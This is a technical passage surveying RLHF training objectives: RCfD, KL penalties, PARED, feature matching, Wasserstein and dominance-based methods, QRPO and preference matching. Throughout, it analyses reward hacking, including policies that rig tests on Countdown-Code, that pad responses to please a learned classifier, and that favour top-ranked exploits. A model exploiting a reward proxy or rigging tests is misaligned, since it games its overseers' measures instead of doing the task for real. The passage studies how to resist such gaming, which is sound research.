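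The danger is that the regressor predicts too high a score. Some prompts have no high-scoring honest answer, for instance because the question assumes something false. A real demonstration for such a prompt would score low and set a low target. If the regressor predicted 4 where an honest answer scores 2, RCfD would penalise honest answers and train the policy to find another way to reach 4.

RCfD also inherits biases from its data. If the demonstrators gave worse answers to questions in an unfamiliar dialect, those answers would score lower, and RCfD would train the policy to answer such questions worse too. Maximising the score would at least train the policy towards better answers in both familiar and unfamiliar dialects. If the reward model instead scores every answer to a question in that dialect one point too low, the error cancels, because the demonstration's score is also one point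 too low. Rita and colleagues point out that, unlike imitation, RCfD may not copy the demonstrators' style, but it relies more on the starting model's quality and the reward model's fairness.

### Whether a KL penalty is still useful

Rita and colleagues describe RCfD as an alternative to tuning a KL penalty, and their results show that it can work without one. But PPO's clipping also slowed the policy's drift, and they restrained the policy further by training only a small set of added weights (LoRA) instead of the whole model.

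The RCfD objective rewards a policy for matching the target score, whichever responses it gives. If the target for a prompt is 4 and a thousand different responses score 4, a policy that always gives the same one earns the full reward, and so does a policy that gives only exploits that score 4. A KL penalty favours giving these responses in the same proportions as the reference policy, which preserves variety and keeps rare exploits rare. Its coefficient $\beta$ would also be easy to set, since every value from 0.02 to 0.1 left the average score within 0.1 of the target in the earlier example with normal scores. Combining the RCfD objective with a KL penalty therefore seems like a good idea, although the experiments didn't test it.

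The KL penalty helps only if the reference policy rarely produces the exploit. Damani and colleagues tried KL coefficients of 0, 0.001 and 0.01 on Countdown-Code, and none of them prevented hacking. The penalty may simply have been too small. The policy started from a model that had learned from demonstrations of which 10% were rigged. If that model rigged 10% of its own responses, always rigging them would add only $\log 10 = 2.3$ nats of KL divergence, a penalty of 0.023 points at the largest coefficient, while passing every test earned up to 1 point. Damani and colleagues instead argue that the penalty works on individual tokens, whereas hacking is a property of the whole response, but the penalties on the tokens add up to the penalty on the response.

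### Related methods since 2024

RCfD appears to have no published replication or direct successor from 2025 or 2026. The evidence for it is still the original three experiments, which used 7-billion-parameter models and one judge. Several newer methods train a policy to resemble demonstrations, but they match more than a single score.

The closest method is PARED, from *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026). It reduces each response to eight numbers: a helpfulness score, a harmlessness score, its length and the proportions of five topics. A simple classifier learns to separate demonstrations from the policy's responses using these numbers, their squares and their products. The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability that a response is a demonstration. Because the classifier uses squares, the reward can peak at a typical value of a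 score and fall on both sides, much as RCfD's does.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 4,000 demonstrations from GPT-5.1, half for adults and half for children, and used another language model as the judge. For comparison, they also directly maximised the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. Win rates are against the original Qwen model.

| Training | From the original model | After supervised fine-tuning |
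|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning alone | 79.0% | |
| Maximising the two scores | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

After supervised fine-tuning, maximising the scores made the model worse, while PARED made it better. This is the best recent evidence that resembling demonstrations can work better than maximising the same scores. But the two methods did equally well when starting from the original model, and maximising the scores did better with a Gemma model after supervised fine-tuning, where it won 75.9% of comparisons while PARED won 61.8%.

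It is also unclear whether closer matching caused the improvement. The eight numbers moved closer to those of the demonstrations when training started from the original Qwen model, but further away when it started from the fine-tuned model, where PARED did best.

PARED also shows how a reward learned from demonstrations can go wrong. The first classifier gave length a positive weight, so it tended to rate longer responses as more like demonstrations. When Wiliński and colleagues kept the classifier fixed, the fine-tuned policy's responses grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. The classifier eventually rated the policy's responses as more like demonstrations than the demonstrations themselves. Retraining it on the policy's latest responses kept the length near 648 tokens and raised the win rate from 58.1% to 85.8%. RCfD's squared distance avoids this problem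 because a response of 1,480 tokens is far from a target of 532, regardless of what the policy wrote at the start.

Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, dispense with named scores altogether. A frozen copy of the starting model turns each text into a long list of internal activations, $\phi$. Training then reduces

$$\big\|\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\phi(x, y)] - \phi(x, y_d) \,\big\|^2,$$

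the squared distance between the policy's average activations and those of the real continuation. With so many features, an exploit that matches one of them by accident is unlikely to match the rest. In coding and translation, this method was more accurate than supervised fine-tuning and about as accurate as reinforcement learning with a checking program, without needing a reward model or a checker. Jelassi and colleagues used no KL penalty in these experiments, but in practice they can combine the objective with ordinary next-token prediction, which also ties the policy to real text.

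## Matching the whole spread of scores

RCfD gives each prompt a single target, the score of its demonstration. But good responses to the same prompt can score differently. Suppose three demonstrations for one prompt score 1, 3 and 5, and RCfD compares each of the policy's responses with one of them at random. A policy that always scores 3 has an average squared distance of $(4 + 0 + 4)/3 = 8/3$. A policy that scores 1, 3 and 5 equally often does worse, at $16/3$, because it will sometimes score 5 when the target is 1. In general, the average squared distance is

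$$(\mu - \mu_d)^2 + \sigma^2 + \sigma_d^2,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the policy's scores, and $\mu_d$ and $\sigma_d$ are those of the demonstrations. The policy controls only the first two terms, so it does best by always scoring the demonstrations' average.

To reproduce the spread, training needs a measure of the difference between two distributions of scores. A common choice is the *Wasserstein distance*. For two lists of equal length, sort both, pair the lowest score with the lowest, the second lowest with the second lowest and so on, and average the absolute differences. For the policy that always scores 3, this gives $(2 + 0 + 2)/3 = 4/3$. For the policy that scores 1, 3 and 5 equally often, it gives 0. The general formula is

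$$W(P, Q) = \int_0^1 \big|F_P^{-1}(q) - F_Q^{-1}(q)\big|\, dq,$$

where $F^{-1}(q)$ is the *quantile function*, the score that a fraction $q$ of responses don't exceed.

| Policy's scores | Average score | Average squared distance | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 3 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 1, 3 and 5 equally often | 3 | 5.3 | 0 |
| Always 5 | 5 | 6.7 | 2 |
| 4, but −96 once in 100 responses | 3 | 102 | 2.6 |

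Matching only the average score would allow the last policy, which occasionally gives terrible responses. The other two objectives rule it out, but they rank the first two policies in opposite orders.

Matching a distribution for each prompt requires several demonstrations per prompt. With only one, the Wasserstein distance is the average absolute difference between the policy's scores and the demonstration's score, so the best policy again always gets that score. Pooling the scores from all prompts avoids this problem but loses track of which prompt each score came from. If the demonstrations score 1 on a hard prompt and 5 on an easy one, a policy that swaps these scores matches the pooled distribution perfectly.

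### What a small Wasserstein distance guarantees

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, use this distance to train agents to imitate an expert's attitude to risk. An agent's return is the sum of its rewards over an episode. Two investors can have the same average return even if only one of them risks ruin, so matching only the average doesn't distinguish between them.

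If an agent's returns are within a Wasserstein distance of $\varepsilon$ of the expert's, then:

- their average returns differ by at most $\varepsilon$;
- the averages of their worst fraction $\alpha$ of returns differ by at most $\varepsilon/\alpha$;
- the variances differ by at most $4H\varepsilon$, if returns lie between 0 and $H$.

The second bound holds because the differences in the worst fraction $\alpha$ contribute at most $\varepsilon$ to the integral, and averaging over that fraction divides their contribution by $\alpha$. The bound is weak for rare disasters. At a distance of 0.1, the worst 1% of returns could average 10 points below the expert's worst 1%. In the table, the response that scores −96 contributes only about 1 point to the distance.

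Matching returns under stricter measures needs far more data. Total variation distance, for example, treats returns of 1 and 1.01 as no more alike than returns of 1 and 100. Lazzati and Metelli prove that matching returns under this distance can require a number of demonstrations that grows exponentially with episode length.

They also show that an agent may need to remember its past rewards. In their example, the agent randomly receives a reward of 0 or 1, then always arrives in the same state. The expert then chooses the action whose reward brings the total to exactly 1. An agent that sees only its current state can't do this, so its returns stay at a distance of at least 0.5 from the expert's. Their algorithms therefore let the action depend on the total reward so far. On small random problems with 10,000 demonstrations, one of them reached an average distance of 0.005, compared with 0.068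 for ordinary imitation. When the expert ignored past rewards, ordinary imitation did slightly better.

These were simulations with few states and a known reward function, and they involved no language models. The memory problem doesn't arise in ordinary RLHF, where an episode is a single response. The three guarantees carry over to reward-model scores, though the one for variance requires the scores to have known bounds. But all three concern the proxy reward, so a policy could match every quantile with padded or otherwise exploitative responses.

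### Dominance

Some methods that compare whole distributions aim to make one better than the other, not equal to it. A distribution *stochastically dominates* another (to the first order) if its quantile function is at least as high everywhere. Scores of 2, 4 and 6 dominate 1, 3 and 5, and so do scores of 5, 50 and 500. A constant score of 3 neither dominates 1, 3 and 5 nor is dominated by them.

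*Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to preference data. Like DPO, its method, AOT, doesn't use a reward model and scores each recorded response by $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the amount by which training has raised the response's log-probability. AOT aims to make the distribution of scores for preferred responses stochastically dominate the distribution for rejected ones.

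For each batch, AOT sorts the preferred scores $u$ and the rejected scores $v$ separately, pairs them by rank and minimises

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\!\big(1 + e^{-\beta (u_{(i)} - v_{(i)})}\big).$$

This is DPO's loss with different pairs. *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) describes it as a relaxation of dominance. Optimal transport is the study of how to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement, and for single numbers, pairing by rank achieves this.

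Dominance is a weaker requirement than DPO's. Suppose the preferred and rejected responses score 3 and 0 on one prompt, and 1 and 2 on another. DPO compares the scores within each pair, so the second pair is wrong. AOT sorts the preferred scores and the rejected scores separately, then compares 1 with 0 and 3 with 2. The preferred scores therefore already dominate, even though the policy has moved towards the rejected response on the second prompt. In return, AOT can learn from separate collections of good and bad responses to different prompts.

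Melnyk and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an initial win rate of 17.1% on AlpacaEval. AOT raised this to 31.3% when it treated the data as unpaired and to 29.9% when it used the pairs, compared with 27.7% for IPO and 27.4% for DPO. Differences on six other benchmarks were mostly small. The researchers also tried a squared loss that, like IPO's, has a finite target for each gap. The logistic loss worked better, so AOT, like DPO, has no such target.

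### Dominance as a safety constraint

Safe RLHF, as described earlier, limits the average harm score, or cost, of a policy's responses. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, argue that this neglects rare, severe harm. Their method, RAD, compares the policy's whole distribution of costs with that of the reference policy. Let $G_+$ be the average amount by which the policy's cost quantiles are below the reference policy's, counting 0 wherever they are above. Let $G_-$ be the same for the quantiles where the policy is worse. Then

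$$\text{fall in average cost} = G_+ - G_-, \qquad W = G_+ + G_-.$$

Matching would make both gaps zero, while dominance requires only $G_- = 0$. RAD maximises helpfulness, with a KL penalty, subject to $G_+ \ge \kappa$.

That constraint doesn't guarantee dominance, because it places no limit on $G_-$. Suppose the reference policy's costs are −1, 0 and 1, and the trained policy's are −40, 0 and 10. Then $G_+$ is 13, which satisfies the constraint at the paper's setting of $\kappa = 10$, even though the highest cost has risen from 1 to 10. Any policy that lowers the average cost by $\kappa$ also satisfies the constraint, since $G_+$ is never smaller than the fall in average cost. With equal weight on all quantiles, RAD's constraint is therefore no stricter than a limit on the average cost. However, Chittepu and colleagues say that $G_-$ typically approaches zero during training.

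RAD can also give more weight to the highest costs. If only the worst third of costs counted in the example, the policy would fail, because its cost there is 10 and the reference policy's is 1. When $G_-$ is zero, the weighted constraint guarantees that the average cost, computed with the same weights, falls by at least $\kappa$.

The experiments fit this analysis. Chittepu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model and used the cost model to judge whether responses were safe. They also had GPT-4o-mini compare responses to HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training.

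| Method | Safe responses | Wins against Safe RLHF on HarmBench | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | | |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, only the highest costs | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| RAD, exponentially growing weights | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

Equal weights gave no improvement over Safe RLHF, while both versions in the table that emphasise high costs did somewhat better. But another such version lost slightly more often than it won, and results varied by several points between the three runs of each method. Counting only the highest costs also made responses less helpful according to the reward model, while exponential weights did not. Three of the same researchers return to a limit on average cost in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*.

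### Replacing scores with ranks

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, choose the target distribution in advance. Their method, QRPO, replaces each score with its rank among the reference policy's responses to the same prompt:

$$u(y) = \Pr_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(y') \le r(y)\big].$$

A response that scores at least as high as 90% of the reference policy's responses gets a reward of 0.9. If ties are rare, the reference policy's own ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of raw scores. Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy then has ranks with density

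$$p(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta} - 1)}.$$

For small $\beta$, the average rank is very close to $1 - \beta$ and the KL divergence is very close to $\log(1/\beta) - 1$. No response can become more than about $1/\beta$ times as likely as it was under the reference policy.

| $\beta$ | Average rank | KL divergence | Largest rise in any response's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.3 nats | 10 times |
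| 0.01 | 0.99 | 3.6 nats | 100 times |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 5.9 nats | 1,000 times |

Matrenok and colleagues note that this policy is close to best-of-$n$ with $n = 1/\beta + 1$.

Heavy tails do not affect any of these values. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, one response in 100 million scored above 10,000. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal QRPO policy would produce such responses at most once in 10 million attempts, and raising their scores to a billion would not change the policy.

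In the three-response example, the plain answer has a rank of 0.70, the better answer 0.99 and the exploit 1. At $\beta = 0.05$, QRPO's optimal policy gives the better answer 95% of the time and the exploit 4%. With PAR, the sigmoid reward, the better answer's share could reach at most 60%. QRPO does well here because the exploit ranks only 0.01 above the better answer, a lead equal to the exploit's probability under the reference policy. But the exploit still ranks highest, so the policy favours it when $\beta$ is small enough, and at $\beta = 0.001$ produces it almost every time.

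Ranks also discard information. If all the reference policy's responses are about equally good, QRPO still favours the top tenth as strongly as if they were far better than the rest. And once all of a policy's responses score above everything the reference policy writes, they all have a rank of 1, so further improvements don't increase the reward. Matrenok and colleagues suggest updating the reference policy, but each update raises the cap on probabilities. At $\beta = 0.1$, five stages could turn a top-ranked exploit that appears once in a million responses into one that appears about once in ten.

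### How QRPO trains and performs

Knowing the distribution of ranks also simplifies training. The optimal policy's formula contains the normalising constant $Z$, which is very hard to estimate from raw scores. For normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a reasonable estimate would take about $10^{40}$ samples. DPO avoids the problem by comparing two responses, so that $Z$ cancels. For ranks, $Z = \beta(e^{1/\beta} - 1)$ exactly, so QRPO can learn from single recorded responses by minimising

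$$\left(u(y) - \beta \log Z - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{2}.$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, the term $\beta \log Z$ is 0.77, so training at first makes a response more likely only if its rank is above 0.77. Even for a response with a rank of 1, the target is only 10 times its probability under the reference policy. If the probability rises above that, the loss pushes it back down.

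The researchers trained 225 models with each of four methods and used validation data to choose the best ones. Two of the methods, SimPO and REBEL, are related to DPO. SimPO adjusts for length, and REBEL fits differences in scores. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for two models, each trained on two datasets, and the share of tests passed on LeetCode programming problems.

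| Method | Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | LeetCode (Llama 8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.7% | 39.4% | 42.1% | 38.8% | 30.2% |
| SimPO | 49.2% | 47.0% | 44.0% | 38.8% | 22.3% |
| REBEL | 46.3% | 39.5% | 40.7% | 31.5% | 26.1% |
| QRPO | 50.6% | 49.8% | 44.4% | 38.8% | 32.7% |

QRPO was best or tied for best in every column, often by a small margin. The experiments didn't include PPO or GRPO, and they didn't test whether ranks prevent reward hacking. The ranks were also crude. For the chat models trained on Magpie-Air, the researchers compared each response with just one response from the reference policy, so its rank could only be 0 or 1.

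Knowing the optimal policy doesn't guarantee that training reaches it. The best chat results came from a $\beta$ of 0.0003, for which the optimal policy is only about 7 nats from the reference policy. At small values of $\beta$, models improved quickly but later got sharply worse. The researchers think this happens because the loss at these values lowers the probability of most recorded responses without controlling which other responses become more likely.

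QRPO could also be used to match demonstrations. In one of the preference datasets, preferred responses had an average rank of about 0.91 and rejected ones about 0.45. A $\beta$ of 0.09 would give the optimal policy the same average rank as the preferred responses. The researchers didn't choose $\beta$ this way, but doing so would base the strength of the penalty on the data, much as RCfD does with the target score.

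### Matching a distribution over responses

Two other methods sound similar but specify how often the policy should give each response. Neither compares the policy's scores with those of demonstrations.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, want a policy to reflect the preferences of a population. If 51% of people prefer A, the policy should give A 51% of the time. In general, they aim for

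$$\pi(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(y')}}.$$

Xiao and colleagues call this *preference matching*, and intend it only for prompts without a single correct answer. The usual KL penalty doesn't achieve it, because it preserves the reference policy's biases. They prove that an entropy bonus with a coefficient of exactly 1 does, and that any other regulariser that works differs only by terms that leave the optimum unchanged.

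An entropy bonus doesn't favour fluent text, so using it directly produced gibberish. A 1.3-billion-parameter model reached a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 under a KL penalty. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each step. Xiao and colleagues therefore penalised meaningless responses heavily and matched preferences only among the rest. Compared with standard RLHF, this reduced the KL divergence between the policy and the reward model's preferences by 41% for the 1.3-billion-parameter model and 29% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

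Those figures measure agreement with the reward model, including its errors. In the three-response example, preference matching would produce the exploit 98% of the time. Preference matching also favours opinions that can be worded in more ways. If the reward model gives 0.04 to the only wording of opinion A and 0 to each of ten wordings of opinion B, the policy expresses A only 9% of the time, although people slightly prefer it to any one wording of B. A KL penalty handles this better if the reference policy divides B's probability among its wordings.

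*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) aims to match "the full reward distribution". In practice, its target is the reference policy with each probability multiplied by $e^{15r}$ and rescaled, where $r$ is the reward after GRPO-style normalisation within the group. This is the familiar optimum under a KL penalty with a coefficient of 1/15. The novelty is in the training, which minimises a squared error like QRPO's but learns the normalising constant $Z$ with a small extra network.

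To stabilise training on long answers, FlowRL also divides the log-probabilities by the number of tokens, which changes the target. If every answer had 1,000 tokens, the policy with the lowest loss would be the optimal one for a KL coefficient of 1/15,000, which hardly restrains the policy.

Zhu and colleagues report average scores on mathematics benchmarks 10.0% higher than GRPO's and 5.1% higher than PPO's, with more varied solutions. On such tasks, all correct solutions usually get the same reward. Keeping several kinds of correct solution is useful and doesn't require the policy to keep any wrong ones.

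### Whether low scores are worth reproducing

Whether a policy should reproduce scores of 1, 3 and 5 depends on why the demonstrations' scores differ, which can't be determined from the scores alone. If the 1 came from a careless annotator, matching the distribution trains the policy to give careless answers a third of the time. If the demonstrations are a brief answer, a medium one and a detailed one, and the reward model gives more detailed answers higher scores, all three may be equally good for different readers. Training the policy to always score 3 would then remove the brief and detailed answers.

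When decisions involve risk, the spread of scores can be part of what the expert is demonstrating. A cautious investor may accept a lower average return to avoid large losses, and an imitator that matched only the average could take risks the investor would refuse. But nobody would want the imitator to lose money as often as the investor did if it could avoid those losses without taking other risks.

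For most chatbot responses, there is little reason to reproduce low scores. A policy that always scores 5 stays within the range of the demonstrations, where the reward model is more likely to be reliable, yet it does worse on both the squared distance and the Wasserstein distance than a policy that always scores 3. Penalising only scores above 5 would avoid this and still discourage the extreme scores that exploits tend to get. Variety doesn't require low scores either, since a thousand different poems could all score 5, and a KL penalty can preserve that kind of variety.
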